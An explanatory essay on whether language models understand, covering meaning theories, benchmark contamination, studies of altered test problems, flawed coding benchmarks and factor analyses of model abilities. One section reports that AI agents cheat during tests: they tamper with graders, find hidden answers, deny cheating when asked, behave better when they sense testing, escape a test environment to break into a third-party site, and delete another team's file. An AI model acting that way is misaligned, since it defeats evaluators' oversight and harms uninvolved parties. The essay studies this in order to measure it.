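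Later models can do better when familiar patterns would lead to the wrong answer. Zimmerman and colleagues gave models the rules of invented languages without any examples, and chose rules that conflicted with common patterns in ordinary text. They collected 50 answers per rule from each model. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that models may form abstractions because these help compress text, which is close to Sutskever's argument. However, the one model in the study that had only been pretrained, a version of Llama, shifted its answers less in the direction the rules required. The results are therefore better evidence about current models than about prediction by itself.

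### Meaning as a matter of relations

Bender and Koller could accept all the mathematics and still deny that their octopus knows what "coconut" means, because it has never connected the word with a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that this assumes a word's meaning depends on what it refers to. "Justice" doesn't refer to an object anyone could point at, and "perpetual motion machine" can't refer to anything. People once used "morning star" and "evening star" without knowing that both were Venus.

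A postage stamp could be made of glass, too small to see or larger than a house, and people would still recognise it as a stamp if someone paid for it and attached it to a letter to get the letter delivered. The philosophical view called conceptual role theory holds that the meaning of "stamp" lies largely in its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery. When credit cards appeared, people knew immediately that they could buy stamps with them. Similarly, most people who use the equation *f = ma* know little about what force and mass ultimately are, but they know how the three quantities are related.

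If meaning consists of such relations, a model could learn it by predicting text. People's concepts shape what they write, so those concepts are a hidden cause of the text, just as the coin is a hidden cause of the flips. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the concepts from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They also describe AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, but it often correctly arranges the parts of a protein around the place where a zinc ion belongs.

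AlphaFold shows that a network can infer something it has never observed, but not that every text predictor does so. Piantadosi and Hill hold that researchers can tell what a system means only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its design, training data or training objective. This view counts against Bender and Koller, who argue from the training data, and equally against anyone who concludes that a model understands because it was trained to predict. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick likewise thinks that researchers should settle the question by studying models' representations, not by thought experiment alone.

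The main objection to the theory is that relations between words alone don't determine what the words are about. Suppose the documents record the coin flips as *a* and *b*. A model can learn that some documents are mostly *a* and others mostly *b*, and how likely each letter is to come next. But everything it had learned would still be true if *a* and *b* swapped places throughout, so nothing in the documents shows which letter stands for heads.

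Ordinary language is much less symmetrical. Someone who swapped "hot" and "cold" would also have to swap "fire" and "ice", then rewrite what people say about cooking, clothes and the seasons, and eventually something wouldn't fit. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that models trained on text capture much of how colours relate to one another, and that a few examples linking words to the world are enough to link the rest. This suggests that the models had already learned most of the relations from text but still needed a few links to the world.

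*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even if words stand for concepts in people's minds instead of things in the world, which makes their link to the world looser, we still have to explain how a model gets that link. Even theories that define meaning by the inferences a word allows require some contact with the world, such as a person pointing and saying "this is a cat". Putnam's imaginary planet shows the difficulty more clearly, because its inhabitants could relate "water" to rain, thirst and rivers exactly as English speakers do while referring to a different liquid.

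A defender of models could combine two theories. A model would grasp a concept through its relations to other concepts, and the model's place in a community of speakers would settle what the word refers to, as Mandelkern and Linzen propose. This is compatible with Piantadosi and Hill's view, because they treat reference as one part of a word's role that matters for some words and not for others. The combination works only if a model counts as a member of the community.

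### Rewards for correct answers

Likely text is often wrong. Suppose 70% of the people who answer a question online make the same mistake and the rest answer correctly. A model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to the mistake and 0.3 to the right answer has an average loss of 0.88 bits. Assigning 0.01 to the mistake and 0.99 to the right answer would raise the loss to about 4.7 bits. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to reproduce the mistake, even if it has other evidence that the answer is wrong. The best predictor might well be able to produce the right answer, because this would help it predict what an expert would write, but giving that answer in a document that looked like a beginner's work would not improve its predictions.

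Reinforcement learning on checkable problems changes this incentive because it rewards correct results rather than likely text. Its objective does not compare the output with human text, so the split into entropy and divergence no longer applies, and the best answer may be one that nobody would have written.

Training that rewards correct answers gives supporters a new argument. A model that keeps getting new problems right must be responding to features that correlate with correctness. In mathematics or programming, those features may be closer to the subject itself than the features that make text likely. However, a model can also earn the reward with rules of thumb if the grader checks only the final answer. A pass-or-fail grade also provides at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, whereas pretraining provides feedback on every token.

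Developers also have to choose the problems. In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, Sutskever said that pretraining had spared them this choice, because they used all the text they could get. He suspected that they now take inspiration from the benchmarks they want a new model to look good on. He imagined two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever thought current models were like a more extreme version of the first.

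By then he believed that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His example was a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. This is an anecdote, and he offered his explanations only as possibilities. Models have since proved new theorems, which could not have been in any set of practice problems with known answers. But mathematical results are among the easiest to check automatically, so success in mathematics doesn't show how well the training carries over to work that is harder to grade.

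In 2023, Sutskever was describing what very good prediction would require, and his later doubts are consistent with that. But they make it harder to argue that a particular model understands a subject because it scores well on tests of it.

### Understanding by degrees and in different kinds

In a 2022 survey, language-processing researchers were asked whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Mitchell and Krakauer report that 51% of the 480 respondents agreed and 49% disagreed. The yes-or-no format may partly explain the near-even split.

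Piantadosi and Hill think that understanding grows by degrees. People meant something by "water" long before chemists discovered its composition, and the discovery enriched the concept by connecting it with hydrogen and oxygen. Piantadosi and Hill likewise see no reason to think that a system with only one kind of input has no meaning, even if adding cameras or other sensors would clearly enrich its concepts.

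The coin example has no sharp boundary either. A rule based on three flips already gives a crude estimate of which coin produced them, and a rule based on more flips would give a better one. Loss is a poor measure of this sort of progress, though, because it weights each distinction by how much it helps to predict text rather than by how much it matters to anyone.

Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there are different kinds of understanding as well as different amounts. People learn from little data and build compact models of what causes what, as when astronomy moved from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravity. Such models let people imagine what would happen if something were different and explain it to others. Language models rely on correlations too numerous for a person to hold in mind. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense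 to call those correlations "spurious" if they worked as well as concepts do. They suggest it might be better to recognise a new form of understanding, and mention the "alien" intuition that AI systems seem to bring to chess.

Mitchell and Krakauer expected large statistical models to do best where there is a great deal of recorded knowledge, and people to do best where knowledge is limited but causal mechanisms are strong. That division looks less clear now that models produce original proofs. Speaking of kinds of understanding also carries a risk, since any failure can be taken as a sign of a different kind. The distinction is most useful where it predicts which changes to a problem will make a model fail and which will make a person fail.

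*Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a single framework that people can adapt by choosing the questions a system must answer, the answers that count and the explanations it must give. Under this framework, GPT-4's answer to Hinton counts towards understanding how to plan a paint job. Someone who also wanted it to explain why yellow paint fades would need to add that question. The choice of questions is open to the same criticism as the content of any benchmark, and people with different purposes will choose different questions. A hospital might ask whether a model can recognise dangerous pain from a patient's description, while a philosopher might insist on asking whether it knows what pain feels like.

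## Whether memorised and gamed tests explain the gains

Sutskever suspected in 2025 that developers choose training problems with benchmarks in mind. Training on such problems can still teach a model something useful, but a model learns very little from memorising a test's own questions or finding the answers during the test. If most of the rise in scores came from memorising and cheating, little of it would reflect growth in ability.

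### How questions leak into training data

Most benchmarks are public, and developers train their models on text from the internet, so test questions can end up in the training data. The simplest form of this contamination is an exact copy of a question with its answer, but a paraphrase or translation can distort scores just as much. Contamination is harder to trace in synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. If a developer shows a model some test questions and asks for thousands more like them, the new text may show how to solve the test without copying any of it. Reusing old questions adds to the risk. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed took material from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

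Suppose 20% of a test's questions have leaked and a model answers all of those correctly. If it gets 60% of the rest right, its reported score is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.68

If the previous model scored 50% with no leaked questions, the reported gain is 18 points. Assuming the leaked questions were as hard as the others, 10 of those points are real and the other 8 come from the leak.

The false gain depends on leakage to both models. If the same questions had leaked to the older model, it would have scored 60% instead of 50%, and the reported gain would have been 8 points, less than the real gain. Leakage also adds fewer points to a stronger model's score. It adds L × (1 − p), where L is the share of questions that leaked and p is the model's accuracy on the rest. With 20% leaked, a model that is right 60% of the time gains 8 points, and one that is right 95% of the time gains 1.

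Developers usually check for leaks before training by searching their data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. Such a search would find a copy of GSM8K's problem about Beth's cookies, but not a version in which Omar fills four trays with 24 biscuits each and shares them among 16 guests. To catch that version, a developer can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The developer must judge how similar two texts can be before one counts as a leak, because division problems written independently are also similar in meaning.

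Outsiders rarely see the training data, so they have to check the finished model for memorisation. They can measure the probability the model assigns to the test's exact wording, prompt it to recite questions, or write new questions and see whether its score falls.

### A new version of GSM8K

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied to GSM8K the approach Recht and colleagues had used for ImageNet. They paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems, without AI, and matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to the original. To check the match, they asked 19 people to pick the one new problem out of five. These people succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes.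 Two models trained on text from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

In mid-2024, some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral lost accuracy at almost every size. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing. Even Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

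The strongest models lost the least on this test. The opposite result could have contradicted the view that general ability is growing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong models can solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones, or that leading developers filter their data more carefully. They lean towards the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. But a model that is right 95% of the time can't gain more than 5 points from leaks, so a small gap on such an easy test is weak evidence that its training data were clean.

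Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's wording tended to have larger gaps, but the link was loose. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps without assigning the wording an especially high probability, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it picked up the solutions from synthetic training data. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their training data included a few GSM8K problems. Searching training data for copies of test problems can therefore miss leaks that inflate scores and flag leaks that have little effect.

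### Changed numbers and irrelevant remarks

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Apple researchers Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models. On the original problems, 21 models scored above the middle of their range on the altered versions, as would be expected if the originals had leaked into the training data. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, had a negligible drop from the originals. Changing only the names affected scores slightly, and changing the numbers affected them more. Adding conditions to the problems lowered scores further.

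Mirzadeh and colleagues also thought it revealing that a model's score varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for one model and about 15 for another. Chance could produce that much variation. Each set has 100 questions, so if a model had an 80% chance of answering each one correctly, its scores would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and its highest score across 50 sets would typically be about 18 points above its lowest. The variation is evidence that the models made mistakes, but not that they were matching memorised patterns.

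A second experiment added irrelevant remarks to the problems and had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted five and answered 185. Remarks like this reduced every model's accuracy, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini and by a considerable amount even for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem first didn't generally help.

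Leaked answers can't explain mistakes like o1-mini's, because a memorised answer to the original problem would not have helped. The mistakes look more like the result of a shortcut, turning every number in the problem into an operation. School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so some pupils might make the same mistake. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test pupils, although they argued that a child with real mathematical understanding would not be confused by changed names.

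Reasoning models of the time had a similar weakness in harder mathematics. In early 2025 Kaixuan Huang and colleagues published *MATH-Perturb*, which makes small changes to competition problems so that the original method no longer works. On the changed problems, o1-mini's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points and that of a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 by about 13. Newer models have long since replaced both, and the best evidence on them comes from altered physics research, described below.

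### Puzzles of increasing size

Another way to avoid leaked answers is to use puzzles that can be made larger without limit. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and other Apple researchers did this in *The Illusion of Thinking*. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less working, even though they had room for more. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

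Alex Lawsen soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as an author. In another of Apple's puzzles, the solver must ferry pairs of people across a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. Lawsen pointed out that with a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so Apple had marked models down for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also argued that the longest Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limits, and that models could write a short program that printed the solution. Lawsen later described the reply as a joke that had got out of hand, and acknowledged mistakes in it.

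The point about the river is right, but the one about output limits holds only for the larger towers. At about ten tokens per move, a ten-disk solution needs roughly 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 Apple allowed, but a 15-disk solution needs over 300,000. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Given solvable river puzzles, models easily handled more than 100 pairs, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work through it in stages.

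Apple's scoring also makes a gradual decline look like a collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes seven disks without error in 88% of attempts, ten disks in 36% and twelve disks in under 2%. A person who knew the method perfectly would also make a mistake somewhere in the 4,095 moves that twelve disks require. The results are good evidence that the models of 2025 couldn't reliably carry out long procedures by writing out every step, but weaker evidence that they didn't understand the procedure.

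### Publishing only the best result

Developers can also inflate a ranking without training on any test. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Kearns cites *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and colleagues (2025), as showing that companies distorted these rankings by reporting results selectively. Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tried 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. A company that does this can publish the best rating and withdraw the rest.

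If all 27 versions are equally good and chance alone gives their ratings a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated one will look about 20 points better than it is. Fresh votes after the release would gradually correct this. If the versions really differ, picking the best is an improvement, though only at winning votes. Picking the best version can change which company ranks first, but the effect is too small to explain why the models of 2026 do so much better than those of 2023.

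### Two coding benchmarks

Leaks and faulty scoring have done more damage to programming tests. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, contains 500 tasks from open-source projects. A model receives a bug description and the code from before the fix, and its changes must pass tests it can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised other developers to stop reporting scores on it.

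Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required details that the task description didn't mention, such as the name of a function. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%, compared with the best reported score of 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 had nevertheless solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning identified it as a setting introduced in a later version of the software. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, and the best score on the benchmark had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months. Memorisation could therefore account for a gain of that size, although older models may have memorised some of the same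 fixes and a few of the 31 solutions may have been lucky guesses.

To look for recall more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each task. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or the wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so, including the line numbers, when given little more than a task's identification code. GPT-5 had been given the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed them. The published examples show that the models recalled some tasks, but not how often.

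OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 of its tasks. For many tasks, the hidden tests barely checked the feature the model was supposed to add, and one test would have rejected every correct solution. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's automated review had flagged 27.4% of the 731 tasks as broken, and its human reviewers had flagged 34.1%.

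The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If between 27% and 34% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only sound ones could score at most 66% to 73%. At least 8 to 14 points of the 80.3% therefore came from broken tasks, which a model might pass by guessing well, by cheating or because the tests are lenient. Even if every pass on a broken task was undeserved and the earlier model passed no broken tasks, at least 23 of the 57 points gained would have come from sound tasks. Some of those points may also have come from cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

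### Agents that cheat during a test

An agent with tools may find the answer in its files, including the project's history, or online, even if the answer never leaked into its training data. It may also tamper with the program that marks its work. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent uses information that the test's designers did not mean it to have.

Such cheating is common. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that in July the British government's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. The institute had not prompted any of them to cheat. It counted any action that went outside the task's limits or broke an explicit rule as cheating, and it treats its figures as minimums because the model that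 reads the transcripts can miss cases. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment that same month and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

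Subtracting these rates from a benchmark score would not correct it, because Gray Swan designed the scenarios to reveal cheating and some of what it counts as cheating would not raise a score. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using. The ranking is evidence against the idea that the best models owe their scores to cheating, since GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest and cheated least. But models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and they may behave better when they do.

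In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants shortcuts in the tasks of an existing benchmark to measure cheating within an ordinary capability test. A program can reliably detect when an agent uses a shortcut, without relying on a human reader or another model to spot the cheating.

### Unpublished problems that models solve

If memorised answers explained most of the gains, models would do badly on hard problems with unpublished answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 such problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert in the field about a day or less, and each has a numerical answer that is hard to guess. The table shows how many problems each model solved with and without web access.

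| Model | With web access | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Many contributors altered a calculation from one of their recent papers, so the test does for physics research roughly what GSM-Symbolic did for school arithmetic. One problem takes a published calculation about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime and asks for the result in four. With web access, the weaker models, Gemini and GLM, used the published five-dimensional formulas, which no longer apply, an error that resembles the failures of 2024. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, adapted the formulas correctly.

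The models had memorised a great deal, but not the answers to the problems. Several problems depend on formulas that a person would have to look up, yet the leading models did nearly as well without the web as with it. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to memory of the research literature. Whether that counts against a model depends on what the test is meant to measure. Knowing the literature is part of the ability to do a physicist's calculations, but it would be a source of irrelevant variance in a test of reasoning from first principles.

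Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leaks entirely, because some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions. They ran each model only once, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. They first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found errors in the experts' own solutions. Correcting an answer key only where a model disagrees with it can favour that model, though two independent calculations are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number. These weaknesses don't come close to explaining the 49 correct answers as recall.

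Less than two years earlier, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) had also tested models on new problems, 57 of them, ranging from undergraduate to research level. It concluded that the best models were "still of limited use for researchers". The two sets of problems differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but memorised answers can't explain the change because both sets were new.

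### How much inflation can explain

The share of the gains that is false varies from test to test. On GSM8K, scores rose from 20.6% for one of OpenAI's models in 2021 to about 95% for the leading models of early 2025. The largest gap in GSM1k would account for roughly a tenth of that rise, and the leading models had almost no gap. On SWE-bench Verified, recall could account for all the progress in the benchmark's last six months. On SWE-Bench Pro, broken tasks and copied solutions leave the size of the real gain unknown. Inflation can therefore determine which of two closely matched models looks better, or make a late gain on a public test meaningless, but it can't explain why models now solve unpublished research problems.

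A better estimate would need old and new models to take both the public test and a secret new version of it. The false part of the gain is then

(new model's public score − its secret score) − (old model's public score − its secret score)

In the leakage example this is (68 − 60) − (50 − 50) = 8 points. If the secret questions were 5 points harder for both models, the result would still be (68 − 55) − (50 − 45) = 8. The older model must be one trained on data that predate the test, like the two in the GSM1k study, because leaks that affect both models equally would cancel out.

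Such a test has to be large. With 1,000 questions in each version, the estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points, just enough to detect a false gain of 8 points. With 50 questions, the margin is about 27 points. Specialists should write the questions specifically for the test, as OpenAI now recommends, and check the answer key before any model sees the questions. Both models would need to run in the same harness, without access to the answers. Planted shortcuts like Efroni's would show whether either model tends to exploit them.

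Even this design would miss the effect of practice on similar problems, which raises public and secret scores alike. Researchers could remove the advantage some models get from extra practice by giving every model the same practice, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt did, or by using kinds of problems that none of the models has practised.

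## Whether one general ability lies behind many scores

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others. Leaks and cheating can raise a model's score on a particular test, but they don't explain this pattern. Epoch AI compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

The same pattern exists in people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively, and proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called g, lay behind them. Freiesleben notes that most psychologists today accept a general factor as a good summary of those correlations but still argue about whether g is a real thing in the mind.

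### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between tests and works back to hidden causes that could have produced them. Suppose every test's scores are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With one hidden factor F, a model's score on test i is

scoreᵢ = λᵢ × F + eᵢ

A given model has the same value of F on every test. The loading, λᵢ, measures how strongly test i depends on F, and eᵢ is everything specific to that test, including luck. If the eᵢ terms are uncorrelated with F and with each other, two tests correlate only because both depend on F, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

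Take a mathematics test with a loading of 0.9, a coding test with 0.8 and a reading test with 0.7.

| Pair of tests | Loadings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and coding | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics and reading | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Coding and reading | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |

A researcher sees only the last column. Multiplying 0.72 by 0.63 brings in the mathematics loading twice and the other two once each, and dividing by 0.56 removes those two:

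λ(mathematics) = √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = √0.81 = 0.9

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that comes from the factor, so F accounts for 81% of the variance in mathematics scores, 64% in coding and 49% in reading.

Three correlations are just enough to fix three loadings, so most sets of three positive correlations would yield loadings, whatever had produced them. Adding a fourth test makes it possible to check the theory. A writing test with a loading of 0.6 should correlate with the other three at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. Multiplying each of these by the correlation between the remaining two tests should give the same product, and 0.54 × 0.56, 0.48 × 0.63 and 0.42 × 0.72 all equal 0.3024. If real correlations broke this rule by more than chance allows, one factor would not be enough to explain them.

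Even a perfect fit does not establish what F is. It could be a general ability to reason, or it could be the number of parameters in each model, on a logarithmic scale. Larger models might do better at mathematics, coding and reading for three unrelated reasons. If size correlated with those scores at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the table would be the same. One way to check is to compare models of equal size. If size were the whole explanation, the scores would not be correlated among those models.

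In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests could correlate without a single cause if they draw on overlapping sets of many small, independent skills. If the mathematics test drew at random on 81% of those skills, coding on 64% and reading on 49%, the expected correlations would again be 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, therefore separates "psychometric g", a statistical regularity, from "psychological g", a single capacity that causes it. Under Thomson's theory, a form of the regularity exists but the single capacity does not.

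Studies usually report how much of the variance their largest factor explains, but that percentage depends heavily on the method. In the three-test example, F explains 65% of all the variance in scores (the average of 81%, 64% and 49%) and 100% of the shared variance, which excludes whatever is specific to each test. Many researchers instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most and doesn't separate out test-specific error. On the same three correlations, its first component explains 76% of all the variance.

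### Early studies of language models

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 applied these methods to models that are now obsolete. Kearns describes all of them.

Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 34 tasks from HELM, a Stanford collection of benchmarks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They settled on three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension explained the most shared variance, 33%, and correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. The reasoning factor covered mathematics tests but also BBQ, the test of social bias. Desai and colleagues later found that accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning scores. The three-factor solution fitted the data poorly by the usual standards of social science, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few models.

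David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) began with 3,862 open models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. They hoped to find the abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human intelligence on which Hendrycks and colleagues based their battery, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. Two other factors did fit the scores. One covered reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The other was a general factor that loaded on every test, at 0.81 on average, and explained about 66% of the variance. Model size accounted for only a quarter of the variation in this general factor. Krakauer writes that Ilić and Gignac concluded that the scores reflect achievement rather than intelligence, because they found little sign of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

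Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) wanted to forecast scores more than to explain them. An ordinary scaling law needs a costly set of training runs for each family of models. They instead took published scores for 77 models on seven benchmarks and reduced them to three principal components, which explained 96.7% of the variance. The first alone explained about 80%. They assumed that within a family such as Llama, each component rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power, though some families gain more from the same computing power than others. They fitted these "observational scaling laws" to weaker models and predicted stronger models' performance on harder tasks more accurately than formulas based on computing power or size alone.

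That success doesn't require a general ability. An outdoor temperature reading predicts both how many people will wear coats and how much ice cream they will buy, even though no shared ability underlies the two.

### Separating size from ability

Kearns's master's thesis at Oxford tests whether the general factor in this earlier work mostly reflected model size. The data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran open models through the same tests with the same software. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 of these models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, tracking objects as people swap them, and working out what shape a piece of drawing code produces.

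The average rank correlation between the sets was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve predicting each score from model size and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48. So size explains part of the tendency for scores to rise together, but most of that tendency remains among models of the same size.

When Kearns ran an ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance, and model size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. An ordinary factor analysis doesn't take parameter counts into account, so a factor can reflect anything that moves many scores at once, including size. Burnell's comprehension factor and Ilić and Gignac's general factor could have arisen in the same way.

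Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, has two layers:

abilityₖ = wₖ × log(size) + uₖ

scoreᵢ = λᵢ₁ × ability₁ + … + λᵢ₅ × ability₅ + eᵢ

Size influences five hidden abilities, and uₖ accounts for differences in those abilities between models of the same size. The abilities influence the scores, and eᵢ accounts for quirks of each task, such as a confusing answer format. Observational scaling laws have no equivalent of eᵢ, so a quirk in one test can affect the estimate of ability. Kearns also replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve that starts at the score expected from guessing, so 50% on a two-option task counts as no skill.

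This statistical model produced three substantial factors instead of the single dominant one. The first rises early as AI models get bigger and covers simple tasks such as counting objects. The second appears at larger sizes and covers logical deduction, sarcasm and jokes. The third appears mostly in the largest models and covers tasks with many steps to keep track of. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was illusory and that this becomes clear once model size is included.

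Kearns's own comparisons don't bear out the part about size.

| Relation between ability and score | Size included? | Shared variance explained by the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | No | 72%, 16% |
| S-shaped curve | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| S-shaped curve | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The dominant factor split when Kearns changed the curve, and adding size to the model afterwards left the shares almost unchanged. The split doesn't rule out a general ability, because the model allows the factors to correlate, and correlated factors may have a common cause. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, for example, places general intelligence above several broad abilities. The three factors also appear at successively larger sizes, so they may partly separate easy, medium and hard tasks rather than three kinds of skill.

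Adding language model size to the statistical model had mixed effects on fit. It slightly worsened the measures of how closely the statistical model reproduces the correlations, but it improved the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which weigh the likelihood of the data against the number of adjustable quantities. That improvement shows that size helps to predict scores, as nearly any relevant fact about a language model would.

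To test prediction, Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to learn how those abilities related to it. The structured model then predicted the top 20% with an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. It beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks. However, the difference between the two methods was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task about the order of events.

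The gap between either method and size alone is much larger and more interesting. A model's scores on 18 tasks predict its score on the nineteenth far better than its parameter count does, so parameter count is a poor substitute for the common factor, whatever that is. The factor could still be something close to size that Kearns didn't measure, such as the amount or quality of training data.

These findings all concern open models from a leaderboard that closed in March 2025, tested on one multiple-choice benchmark. The sample of 4,395 is also less varied than it might seem, because the whole leaderboard held only 64 distinct designs and Kearns, unlike Ilić and Gignac, didn't remove near-duplicates.

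### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 include more recent systems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor was enough. It explained 75% of the variance, and every test had a loading above 0.76 on it. The paper calls this both strong evidence for a general capability factor and a limitation of the benchmarks, since ten tests that measure much the same thing can't reveal a model's particular strengths. It proposes new tests of more basic cognitive skills.

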